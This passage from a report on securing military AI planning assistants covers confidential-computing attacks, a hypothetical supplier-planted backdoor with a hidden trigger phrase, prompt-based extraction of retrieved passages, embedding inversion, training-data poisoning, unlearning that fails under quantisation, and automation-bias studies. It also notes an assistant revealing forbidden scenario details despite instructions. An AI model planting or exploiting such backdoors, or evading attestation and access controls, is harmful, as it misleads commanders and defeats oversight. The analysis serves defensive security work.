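Much of the variation in slowdown comes from how software sends work to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid report that encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each command. In their synthetic test, sending about 181 separate commands per step made the step take 2.4 times as long, but bundling them in advance cut the slowdown to 4%. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, and they measured only how much the protection slows the system, not whether it works. Attestation seems to add little, since *EnclaveX* (2026) found that it slowed inference no more than the confidential virtual machine alone did. These slowdowns seem acceptable for a planning staff, provided engineers tune the software and measure its speed under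 the headquarters' own load.

### Proving how a model was made

Attestation covers a model only from approval onwards. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes how cryptography could also cover the model's earlier history. The framework has six steps: verifying the raw data, selecting and processing it, training the model, evaluating it, generating answers, and removing training data later if necessary.

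Besides signatures, a supplier could use two cryptographic tools. A cryptographic commitment binds the supplier to particular data without revealing it. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The supplier could use such a proof to show that it trained a model on a committed dataset while keeping both the data and the weights secret.

The proofs have to form a chain. If Cᵢ is the commitment to the output of step i, the proof for the next step must show that the step started from the contents of Cᵢ, followed the agreed process and produced the output committed to in Cᵢ₊₁. An answer would then be traceable to the original data.

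Balan and colleagues found no complete pipeline of this kind. Few systems proved that a supplier had correctly selected raw documents and converted them into training data. There was also a gap between training and use. A training proof shows that a certain model exists, and a proof about an answer shows that some model produced it, but these could be different models unless the proofs share a commitment. One system, ZKAudit, had linked training to use, at an estimated cost of $108 to $8,456 per audit.

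Work since then has improved individual steps:

- **Proofs of answers.** These remain slow. *TensorCommitments* (2026) puts them at minutes per question for large language models and proposes lighter commitments that let an auditor check selected parts of a calculation.
- **Fine-tuning.** *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) works on auditing fine-tuning as well as answers, and identifies the memory that large models need as a main obstacle.
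- **Hardware evidence.** *PAL*M* (2026) attests properties of large models using Intel TDX and NVIDIA H100 GPUs, which avoids the slow proofs but requires trust in the hardware.

Forough and colleagues surveyed confidential computing for AI agents and found that no broadly established framework yet joined the parts. For now, the headquarters could ask a supplier for signed records of how it made a model, and perhaps for proofs of a few answers afterwards, but not for a proof of the whole process.

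Even a complete chain of proofs would show only that the supplier followed the agreed process on the committed data. Every proof would still be valid if someone had poisoned that data to create a backdoor.

### A backdoor present before approval

Suppose an employee of the supplier alters the model before delivery so that it understates vehicle weights whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. The headquarters tests the model without using that phrase, approves it and signs its hash. The trusted execution environment then loads that exact file, and the attestation report matches the inventory. Every check works correctly, but none detects the backdoor. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct.

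Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the trigger by chance. If it is three words in order from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are

50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

possibilities. At a thousand tests per second, trying them all would take about 4,000 years. Comparing the model's usual answers with those of a clean copy would not help either, because the two could be identical until the phrase appears.

A backdoor is much easier to find for someone who knows the trigger. Balan and colleagues describe a system, vTune, that uses this to check whether a supplier really trained a model on the customer's fine-tuning data. It plants harmless backdoors in the data and later tests for them, which provides statistical evidence that the training took place. The headquarters would not know a trigger chosen by an attacker, so that backdoor would be much harder to find.

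Scanners can find a different kind of malicious model, one that runs harmful code when someone loads it. One study in the review by Zhou and colleagues found 91 such models on Hugging Face, a public model library. The study's method traces what program code does, so it would not detect behaviour stored in a model's weights.

Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that planted backdoors can survive standard safety training, although Souly and colleagues found that clean training weakened one they tested. A headquarters does better to limit what a backdoor could achieve. It could have a second supplier's model extract the weights and load limits separately, then use ordinary software to compare the two sets of results. Models from different suppliers are less likely to share a trigger, unless both learned it from the same poisoned public text.

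### Attacks on trusted execution

The hardware behind attestation can fail too. In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between a server's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the processor produces the same ciphertext whenever it encrypts the same data at the same memory address, so an observer can recognise repeated values and work out secrets. The equipment cost under $1,000. The researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines and used them to run AI work outside NVIDIA's protection while still presenting valid attestation evidence, according to The Hacker News (2025).

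A later attack, DDRop, needs equipment costing under $200, control of the server's software and brief physical access. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the equipment silently discards some of the processor's writes to memory. The processor then reads old encrypted data as if it were current, because nothing checks its age. On Intel TDX, this gave the researchers full control of protected virtual machines and let them forge attestation. The effect on AMD's system was more limited. No simple software patch can fix the flaw, and both manufacturers said they don't promise to prevent physical attacks.

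Guards and locked rooms make these attacks harder, which helps a headquarters that uses a facility approved for classified work. But the customer usually wants to exclude the administrators of the same company that hosts the hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* notes that the customer has to trust that company not to open the server while distrusting the software it runs there.

Other attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes one that ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in April 2026. A malicious cloud host changes the firmware that starts the server, so AMD's memory protection reports a successful setup even though the setup failed. The host can then read and change the protected memory and forge attestation reports. The attack worked every time in the researchers' tests, and AMD has issued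 firmware fixes. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used software alone to extract the secret from which first-generation SEV-SNP processors derive their attestation keys. Attestation reports from those processors are therefore no longer reliable, even if they show up-to-date firmware.

An attacker may also be able to redirect the connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research in which a client verified a genuine server but then sent its encrypted data to a malicious one. None of the seven tested ways of tying the attestation report to the connection prevented this. On the headquarters' isolated network, the attacker would first need to control a machine inside.

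Until AMD's fix for the April flaw reaches the isolated network and staff install it, a server could be running altered software and still send the headquarters a valid attestation report.

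## Extraction and access control: the Army's review of its command-and-control prototype

An assistant running the exact software a headquarters approved can still show planners documents they have no right to read. This happens when access rules are missing or wrong, even if no one has forged a document or altered the model. A US Army prototype, for example, let any authorised user see everything in it, according to the Army's September 2025 review.

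### What the Army memo found

The prototype is part of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the Army's effort to give commanders one shared, current picture of a battle. *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, divides NGC2 into four layers: the applications soldiers use, a data layer that feeds those applications, computing infrastructure, and the radios and satellite links that carry the traffic. Anduril won a $100 million contract in 2025 to build the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies.

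On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, signed a memo on its security. Breaking Defense first reported the memo, and Reuters also saw it. *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025) gives the fullest account.

The memo stated, "We cannot control who sees what." Any authorised user could reach every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or operational need. The system kept no log of users' actions, so investigators could not have traced someone who misused classified information. It also hosted third-party applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment.

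Chiulli concluded that an adversary could probably gain "persistent undetectable access", and that the Army should treat the system as very high risk. The memo also described "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", as quoted by Pomerleau in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Someone could have exploited these weaknesses, but neither account mentions an intrusion or leak.

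The prototype was a data platform, so the case shows failures of access control, not an attack on a language model. But an assistant built on such a platform would make the same failures easier to exploit. A curious logistics officer could ask for the deception plan, and the search would have no access rule to exclude it.

### The replies and what happened next

Anduril said it had already addressed the concerns in the normal course of development and called the report "an outdated snapshot". Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, which could be true even if the combined system lacked user permissions.

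Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, first replied in a written statement that the review had helped the Army to prioritise and mitigate vulnerabilities (BNN Bloomberg, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, 2025). On 2 October, a trade-press summary by Collins (2025) reported that the Army had resolved the risks. The next day, Garciga told Reuters that he thought one application still had some vulnerabilities, although developers had fixed many problems within days or weeks. Anduril's reply is broad enough to cover permissions and logging, but it does not explain what changed or how anyone tested the changes.

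In Congress, a draft of the 2026 defence bill would have withheld half of the programme's development money until the Army secretary submitted a report, according to The Washington Times (2025). Intelligence Community News' *Palantir earns DISA authorization for PFCS Forward* reports Palantir's February 2026 announcement that DISA had extended the IL5 and IL6 authorisations of the company's cloud service to customers' own hardware, including equipment in the field. NGC2 relies on that service, but the authorisation covers the hosting, so it is not evidence that the applications enforce need-to-know.

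The clearest improvement concerns unverified software. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors by August 2026. An Army official said every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the operational environment. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it.

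There is less evidence about permissions. Axios describes a new login process that spares soldiers from repeatedly typing long passwords, but verifying users' identities does not determine what they may read. GAO says the data layer's analytic services should help with tasks such as managing security and access. It also reports that an Army evaluation of a test in early 2026 postponed a review of system vulnerabilities until future events. None of these accounts describes a test in which users tried to open documents outside their task, or confirms that the system now logs what users do.

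The Army is expanding the system. In June it chose Anduril to lead the common data layer, with Palantir as a partner, according to MeriTalk's *Army Taps Anduril to Lead Data Layer for NGC2*. The work under a contract described in DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (2026) starts with extending that layer to I Corps in the Pacific. I Corps has to coordinate with allied forces, so the system will need to control access to data by nationality as well as clearance. The Army also awarded nine companies $93.6 million to build more applications, according to Ceder's *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (2026). Each new application will need the review that some early ones did not get.

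### Asking for the retrieved passages

Protected text can also leak from a system that has access rules. The simplest method requires only an account. The retrieved passages are in the model's prompt, so a user can ask the model to repeat them, or ask many narrow questions and assemble the document from the answers.

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, made all 25 of the customised chatbots they tested reveal stored text, with at most two questions each. Using 100 questions, they also copied 41% of a 77,000-word book and 3% of a corpus of 1,569,000 words. The 3% comes to about 47,000 words, more than the 32,000 or so copied from the book. A headquarters should therefore measure how much text was extracted as well as the percentage.

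One defence is to block questions that look like attacks. *Silent Leaks* (2025) describes an attack that gets around this by asking ordinary-looking questions about subjects the corpus probably covers. It reports that, across several defences, this attack beat earlier ones by more than 80% in extraction efficiency and 90% in success rate.

These experiments treated the whole corpus as private, whereas planners at the example headquarters are already allowed to read many of the documents that their searches return. If the software removes forbidden passages before the model runs, this attack yields only documents that the planner could have opened anyway. The remaining danger is that a disloyal planner could collect in an afternoon what once took weeks. A daily limit on how much text each user can obtain would help, and it would also slow the copying if a planted instruction made the assistant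 copy documents into its answers.

### Rebuilding text from embeddings

An intruder who steals the embeddings, perhaps from a backup, can try to turn them back into text. The attacker's software guesses a passage, embeds the guess, compares the result with the stolen embedding and improves the guess. If E is the embedding model and v is the stolen list of numbers, the software searches for the text t that gives the highest value of

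cos(E(t), v)

In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) recovered the exact text of 92% of 32-token passages from their embeddings. The attacker had to be able to run the same embedding model as the victim.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed that requirement in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. Their method translates embeddings from an unknown model into those of a model the attacker has, without needing examples of the same text embedded by both. For some pairs of models, they extracted information from as many as 80% of documents. This is weaker than exact recovery because the information might be only a name or a topic, but a place name can be enough to expose a plan.

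The headquarters' passages are a few hundred words long, so recovering one exactly from its embedding would be harder than recovering 32 tokens. An intruder who copied the whole index would not need to invert the embeddings, because the index stores each passage beside its embedding. Inversion matters when staff encrypt the text but leave the embeddings somewhere less protected, assuming they are meaningless numbers. Each embedding should have the same markings and protection as its passage.

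### Recovering fine-tuning data

If the headquarters fine-tunes a model on its own documents, a user may be able to make the model repeat them. *SecureLLM* (Alabdulkareem, Arnold and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier work in which researchers extracted personal information that had appeared in only one training document and found that larger models leaked more.

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a newer attack, in which the publisher of an open model plants a backdoor before release. After a customer fine-tunes the model on private question-and-answer pairs, the publisher can trigger the backdoor to make the tuned model repeat the questions. The researchers recovered 76.3% of 5,000 questions exactly under conditions they considered practical, and 94.9% under more favourable ones.

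The publisher never sees the fine-tuning data or the tuned model's weights, but it must be able to query the tuned model. On the isolated network, only someone inside could do that. The headquarters can avoid this attack by keeping its documents in the index instead of training on them.

### Reading caches and logs

Servers often save the calculations for the beginning of a prompt so they can answer faster when the same text arrives again. If all users share this cache, one user can submit a guess at another's prompt and measure how soon the answer starts. An unusually fast start suggests that someone else recently submitted the same text. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, found caches shared between customers at seven commercial providers.

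This attack confirms a guess about part of a prompt but does not reveal the rest. An attacker could still use it to learn whether planners were asking about a particular bridge. Giving each user a separate cache prevents the attack but makes responses somewhat slower.

A cache of finished answers can leak much more. Suppose an American planner asks when the convoy leaves, and the software saves the answer. If an allied liaison officer then asks the same question, the software may return the saved answer without running the access filter. The software must check the permissions attached to a saved answer before reusing it. Encrypting memory would not prevent this leak, because the server would be delivering the answer through the normal route.

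In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, some of which contained users' conversations. The example headquarters' log is not exposed this way, but it combines questions and passages from every compartment, so an administrator who can read all of it can get around need-to-know. Each entry should therefore carry the restrictions of the passages in it, and nobody should read across compartments without a second person's approval.

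### Three permitted answers that reveal an operation

A user can also work out a secret by combining permitted answers, as the planner did by asking about ferry bookings and radio silence. Suppose the brigade will cross a river at one of six sites, A to F, on one of ten days, which gives 6 × 10 = 60 possibilities. An allied liaison officer is not allowed to see the crossing plan but can ask about medical cover, engineering stores and road closures.

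| Answer the officer may receive | Possibilities left by this answer alone | Possibilities left after adding it to those above |
|---|---|---|
| The field hospital will be fully staffed on days 4 to 6 | 18 | 18 |
| Bridging equipment is going to a depot that serves sites B and D | 20 | 6 |
| Police will close the road to A on day 2, B on day 5, C on day 4, D on day 9, E on day 10 and F on day 6 | 6 | 1 |

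Only site B on day 5 fits all three answers. The officer has to guess that a crossing needs a hospital, bridging equipment and a clear road on the same day, but most military staff would know that.

Executive Order 13526, which sets American classification rules, accounts for this problem by letting officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association that needs protection. Releasability needs the same kind of judgement, but nobody can review in advance every combination of passages a search might return.

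The software could record what each user has learned and refuse any answer that would leave fewer than, say, five possibilities. It would then refuse to give the list of road closures, but the refusal would suggest that the closures matter. Two officers could also get around the limit by dividing the questions between them. And the software would need to hold the date and place of every protected operation to count the possibilities, which would make it an attractive target.

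A better option is to make one of the documents less precise before anyone asks about it. If the coalition version lists road closures only a day ahead, the officer still has four possibilities on day 3 and cannot identify the crossing until day 4, the day before it happens. The operation's security staff have to choose which detail to make less precise, since they know which combinations would reveal the plan.

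Combining data is also an aim of military AI. In GovCIO's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey complained that data was "siloed in all these different places" and described a plan to aggregate it and use AI on it. Separate stores hinder planners, but they also slow down anyone trying to assemble a secret from its parts. An assistant can assemble the secret without the user realising if one broad question retrieves all three documents.

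### Where to enforce the rules

A headquarters can filter passages before the search, filter finished answers, or give each access group its own index or its own model.

| Design | What the model can use | Main weakness | Correcting a wrongly shared document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter before the search | Only passages this user may read | Depends on correct markings and current permissions | Change its tags and clear saved copies |
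| Filter the answer | Everything in the corpus | Misses paraphrases and indirect effects | Change the rule, but earlier answers may have leaked it |
| Separate indexes | Only the group's documents | Duplicate copies become hard to manage | Delete it from each wrong index |
| Separate models | Only what the group's model learned | Expensive, and slow to update | Retrain the affected models |

Filtering before the search is the best default for the example headquarters. A model cannot repeat a passage that never enters its prompt, however the planner words the question. Filtering first also gives the planner the five best passages they may read. If the software instead picks the five best passages overall and then removes three that the planner may not read, the planner gets only two and can infer from the gap that three restricted passages exist on the subject.

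Filtering answers is harder, because restricted information can affect an answer without appearing in it. If a model has the deception plan in its input, it might recommend the coastal road and give only harmless reasons. A filter that searches for the plan's wording would find nothing to remove. The filter is still useful as a second check, since it may catch a codeword from a wrongly marked passage.

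Separate indexes suit a few large groups with stable membership. With three nationalities and six planning tasks, the headquarters would need up to 18 indexes, and a bridge survey that everyone may read would be in all of them. When the engineers replaced the survey, staff would have to replace every copy, or some planners would still see the old load limit. A reasonable compromise is a separate index for each of the most sensitive compartments, including the deception plan, and a filtered index for everything else.

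Separate models are necessary only if the models learn from the restricted documents. With N compartments, the number of possible combinations is

2ᴺ − 1

so ten compartments could need 1,023 models. Two proposals from 2024 try to avoid that number.

### SecureLLM and DOMBA

In *SecureLLM*, engineers fine-tune a small add-on to the model's weights for each data silo, such as a database or a collection of documents. When a user logs in, the software loads only the add-ons that the user's permissions allow. A user without access to the deception plan would use weights that were never trained on it, so no question could extract it. Alabdulkareem and colleagues base their claim of provable security on this separation.

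Combining add-ons is the difficult part, because each has learned from only one silo and some questions need two. One of the paper's methods runs the model separately with each add-on and, for each possible next word, keeps the highest score from any of the runs. This assumes that usually only one silo is relevant and that its add-on will produce the highest score.

The paper tested this on converting questions into database commands. Each artificial database had two or three tables, and some questions needed data from two or three databases. Existing ways of combining add-ons performed poorly, while the paper's methods did much better. These results are encouraging for database searches but only weak evidence about planning, where the model has to reason across long documents.

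The guarantee also depends on correct silos and permissions. It would not have helped the Army prototype, which gave every user access to everything, and it would not stop a user from deducing the river crossing from permitted answers. The paper also notes that one silo may deliberately contradict another to protect a secret, which would matter to a headquarters with a deception plan. A cleared user who loads both silos could receive the cover story if its add-on is more confident. The paper suggests giving more weight to the more confidential silo but does not present this as a tested solution.

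In *SecureLLM*, a user writing for someone with less access can choose to load only the add-ons that the recipient may use. The planning assistant could apply the same idea to retrieval, without any fine-tuning, by searching under the recipient's permissions whenever a planner drafts something for an ally.

DOMBA, proposed by Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2024), uses two models. Each trains on documents from a different set of access levels, and the software combines their predictions so that neither can introduce a word by itself. If the models give the next word probabilities p₁ and p₂, one suitable combination is the harmonic mean:

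h = 2p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂)

Suppose the model that has seen the crossing plan gives "day 5" a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.001. An ordinary average would be about 0.3, but the harmonic mean is about 0.002. The software then rescales the results for all possible words so they add up to 1. Common wording remains likely because both models give it a high probability.

The protection weakens if the same secret appears in both training sets. This could easily happen at the headquarters, where the date of a crossing might be in both an intelligence and a logistics compartment. The combined model would also withhold the date from planners entitled to it, so they would need another way to retrieve it.

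Independent tests of SecureLLM and DOMBA remain scarce. *Permissioned LLMs* (2025) used five public datasets to test a design that, like SecureLLM, loads separately trained add-ons according to the user's permissions. It reported that the controls worked and proposed ways to measure leakage, including one based on attacks that try to detect whether a text was in the training data. But it did not replicate either proposal, and public datasets are a limited substitute for overlapping compartments whose membership changes during an operation.

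### Why training on mixed compartments is hard to undo

If someone puts the deception plan in the logistics folder by mistake, administrators can delete its passages from an index. Any copies in caches, logs and drafts are still text that administrators can identify.

Fine-tuning leaves nothing so easy to find. At each step, the training software adjusts the weights W to reduce the model's error L on a document d:

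Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η ∇L(Wₜ, dₜ)

Here η sets the step size, and ∇L gives the direction in which the error rises fastest. Subtracting the deception plan's adjustment later would not restore the model, because the adjustment for each subsequent document started from weights that the plan had already influenced.

If the plan was document 3,000 of 10,000, the reliable fix is to restore a copy of the model saved before that point and retrain it on the 7,000 documents that followed. If nobody saved a copy, the engineers must start again from the original model. With SecureLLM, they would retrain only the logistics add-on, which is an advantage over a single model trained on everything.

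Faster methods, called unlearning, try to make a model forget particular material. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that these can hide knowledge without removing it. When the methods also tried to preserve general usefulness, models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. Compressing the weights to 4 bits each, a common way to save memory, raised the figure to 83%. A headquarters could test an unlearned model, find it safe, and then restore the secret material by compressing the model for a smaller server.

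### A model trained by several allies

Allies could also train a model together through federated learning. Each country trains a copy on its own documents and sends only the changes to the weights to a central server, which combines them into one model. The documents never leave the country that owns them, but the shared model can still learn what they contain.

*Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes four threats to a federated military LLM. A participant might question the model to extract another country's secrets, or benefit from it without contributing genuine data. They might also introduce subtle reasoning errors or spread false information through the training updates. The paper is a threat analysis with no experiments and no reports of attacks on a real military model, so it is not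 evidence of how often any of these would succeed.

The paper calls all four threats prompt injection, which is too broad. Questioning the model for secrets is extraction, and changing its training data is poisoning. The difference affects the choice of defence, because a filter on users' questions would do nothing about a false bridge limit that an ally had already trained into the weights. Lee and colleagues propose that language models attack and defend the system in exercises supervised by military experts, with further checks after deployment, but they did not test this either.

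Results from other fine-tuned models make the extraction threat plausible, and a coalition would find it especially hard to correct a mistake. If one country discovered that it had trained on a document it should not have shared, it could not remove the document's influence on the model by itself. The other countries would have to stop using the current model and repeat the joint training from an earlier version. If each country instead kept its documents in its own index and answered allied searches under its own rules, it could delete such a document the same day.

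## Human review: an experiment with AI-suggested courses of action

People who want to start using planning assistants now often say that poisoning, tampering, injection and extraction can all be handled by having an officer check every output before anyone acts on it. At the example headquarters, a planner would read each draft, open its citations and sign for it. This keeps a person accountable for the plan, but it protects the plan only if that person notices when something is wrong.

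### The "sticking plaster" argument

In *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), an article from the UK's Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), Stuart Nelson calls human oversight a "temporary and necessary safeguard" that cannot secure military AI by itself. Reviewers may be too slow for systems that act quickly, and they cannot catch manipulated data that looks normal. AI also often writes the explanations they rely on, which can hide the flaw a reviewer is looking for. Nelson therefore wants developers to make the systems themselves robust and to test them under realistic conditions.

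He accepts that human review works well in low-risk, slower settings. Planning a brigade's move is slow enough for review to work, but it is not low-risk. The article contains no data, so its claims need checking against experiments.

### The CAE experiment

In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) connected a language-model assistant to GESI, a military simulation made by the company CAE. Participants had to protect a sensitive site beside a waterway. They directed a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle against threats ranging from lost civilians to armed intruders. Advisers from Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, helped choose the threats.

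The assistant used three OpenAI models. One wrote an overall plan at the start, using US Army manuals it could search. Another suggested the next step within about ten seconds of each new event, and the third answered participants' questions. Participants could ignore all of the assistant's output.

Ten CAE employees took part, none with military experience. Each did four runs, with and without the assistant, at two levels of difficulty. The easy runs had five threats, one after another, and the hard runs had fourteen that could overlap. An eye tracker recorded where participants looked.

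| Average result | Easy, no assistant | Easy, assistant | Hard, no assistant | Hard, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved | 80.0% | 76.0% | 42.1% | 41.4% |
| Time before first investigation | 41 seconds | 48 seconds | 73 seconds | 73 seconds |
| Workload score (higher is worse) | 38.6 | 50.9 | 65.9 | 70.7 |

In the hard runs, participants investigated about two fewer of the fourteen threats with the assistant than without it. This was the assistant's only statistically significant effect on performance in the direct comparisons. One possible reason, based on eye tracking, is that participants spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant and 19–26% less time watching the simulation than they did without it. They rarely questioned its advice, asking roughly one substantial question per run.

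Price and colleagues report no deliberately corrupted advice; the assistant's errors were spontaneous. It placed the site's main entrance on the north side, where there was water, and it confirmed that more armed units were available when there was only one. The researchers judged most of its suggestions credible from the logs, but they did not score accuracy objectively or report how often participants followed bad advice. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often people catch errors. It does provide evidence that reading the assistant's output took time away from the situation that the output described.

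The assistant also revealed future events when participants asked, because the planning model had access to the scenario files. The developers had told it not to reveal these events, but the instruction worked better with some models than others. This supports the earlier advice to keep forbidden passages out of the prompt.

The results are weak evidence of how trained staff would perform. The participants were new to both the task and the software, and the task may have been too simple for advice to help much. The assistant did not know where the units were, and its answers were dense text. Some of the statistical tests also seem to treat the 40 runs as coming from 40 different people, although the comparison that showed the drop in investigations correctly pairs each person's runs. The drop is more relevant to planners who have to check drafts while a crisis develops than to those with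 plenty of time.

### Fast plans with missing parts

Other experiments have focused on the quality of the plans and how quickly they can be written. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), an early demonstration, used a language model to write plans within seconds for a battle in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. The human feedback was the same two scripted corrections each time, so the experiment did not test whether a commander would notice a bad plan.

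The US Air Force reported much better results from DASH 3, a 2025 experiment in which American, Canadian and British operators worked with planning software from seven teams. According to DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, the best software produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of them were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. The organisers watched for hallucinations and saw none.

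These results are more favourable than CAE's, and the participants were real operators. But the Air Force compared the best software with typical human performance, and its account omits who judged the plans and how many there were. The simulation also could not fully include weather, so people added its effects by hand. One operator described some outputs as "about 80% solutions", which leaves someone to find and fix the rest. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) reports that a follow-up in May 2026 also produced faster decisions, but analysis of the data was still under way at the time of the report.

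Faster drafting moves the bottleneck to the reviewer. If software writes a plan every minute and an officer needs 20 minutes to check one, the officer can check three of the 60 plans written in an hour.

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent evaluation, shows what that officer would have to look for. It tested twenty models on mission analysis. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 requirements for the models' briefs. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which builds Thunderforge.

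The best model met 62% of the requirements. Across the main set of models, briefs included 58% of the required points that a single document stated outright, but only 33% of those that a planner would have to infer. Automated sorting classed 60% of the failures as outright omissions and under 2% as incorrect or unsupported content, and left 28% unclassified. In most of these cases, in the paper's words, "there is no wrong sentence to detect". For example, one set of documents named seven partner governments, but a brief that cited the relevant table three times mentioned only "willing regional partners".

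The briefs also contained about four flagged mistakes each, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. A reviewer could catch that kind of mistake by reading the source.

The evaluation has no briefs written by people, so it cannot show whether a human staff would leave out less. A language model graded the briefs. Four trained planners checked a sample of 190 of its judgements and split two against two on 26 of them, even though they had a written requirement to check each brief against.

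### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) measured it in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compared them with 702 young people with some university education from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an earlier experiment in nine countries.

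Participants had seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, described as coming from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Unlike the CAE study, this one included deliberately wrong advice.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. These figures include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the researchers' statistical model estimates rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and views and knowledge of AI.

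Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and AI training explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this is probably an overestimate. The paper says it counted only rounds where the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, yet its total of 516 cadet rounds is about what we would expect if it had counted all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519). Since it counts advice as followed only when someone switched answers, the 45% may include many people who were already right and kept their answer. Rejecting correct advice can still be deadly. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to the paper, the crew had overridden a combat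 system that correctly identified the plane as civilian.

Two features of the experiment probably make review look easier than it would be at the headquarters. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a planner who reads a finished draft may never have formed a separate view. The experiment also tested only whether people followed wrong advice, and could not test whether they noticed when the system failed to warn them of something. *MA-Bench* suggests omissions are the larger problem in written plans.

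Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that the source of the advice had undergone extensive testing. Changing an answer for that reason is sensible if the testing covered the error in question. But an authority to operate is a similar endorsement, and it might lead planners to trust a forged bridge limit more. A long record of good answers could have the same effect. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

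### The case for trained reviewers

The cadets' results are also the best evidence for review. The cadets rejected most of the wrong advice within seconds. Planners have more time, know the operation, and can telephone the engineers.

Visible sources can help planners. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who checked AI answers against retrieved passages did about as well as people who had the full document, and worked faster. Explanations written by a language model also saved time, but they led people to trust the AI too much and made them less accurate. That supports Nelson's warning about machine-written explanations and suggests the headquarters should show planners the original passage instead of a summary. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) found that participants rated a data-analysis chatbot's incorrect claims as less accurate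 when citations led to the steps behind those claims.

These benefits depend on people opening the sources. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that checking sources improved people's judgement. However, people often did not check, and the mere presence of sources made them more confident. Experts can neglect checking too. Of 30 academic reviewers surveyed for *GhostCite* (2026), 23 said they did not check references thoroughly.

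*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that physicians became more accurate with an assistant that cited its sources, but relied on some of its wrong recommendations. Wrong recommendations were uncommon, so the estimate of harm is imprecise, and the study did not compare the assistant with a version that gave no citations.

Having enough time for review is the condition most likely to go unmet. If a headquarters uses the savings claimed for GenAI.mil to cut its planning staff, fewer people will be left to check the drafts.

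### Errors on the page and errors off it

A simple calculation shows when extra time helps. Let c be the share of citations that a planner opens, and d the chance of noticing an error once the citation is open. The share of errors that get past the planner is then

1 − c × d

Suppose the planner opens 30% of the citations and notices 90% of the misquoted figures in them. About 73% of all misquoted figures will go unnoticed. Catching every misquoted figure in the same 30% would reduce this only to 70%, while opening every citation would reduce it to 10%. But if the cited report is itself a forgery, the figures match and the planner's chance of noticing a problem is close to zero, so opening more citations barely helps.

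| Error | What the planner finds in the sources | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The draft misquotes the bridge limit as 60 tonnes | The engineers' report gives 40 | Opening the citation |
| The draft leaves out a caution about spring floods | The caution is on another page of the report | Reading beyond the cited passage |
| A forged report gives a limit of 25 tonnes | The draft and the report agree | An independent survey or a new inspection |
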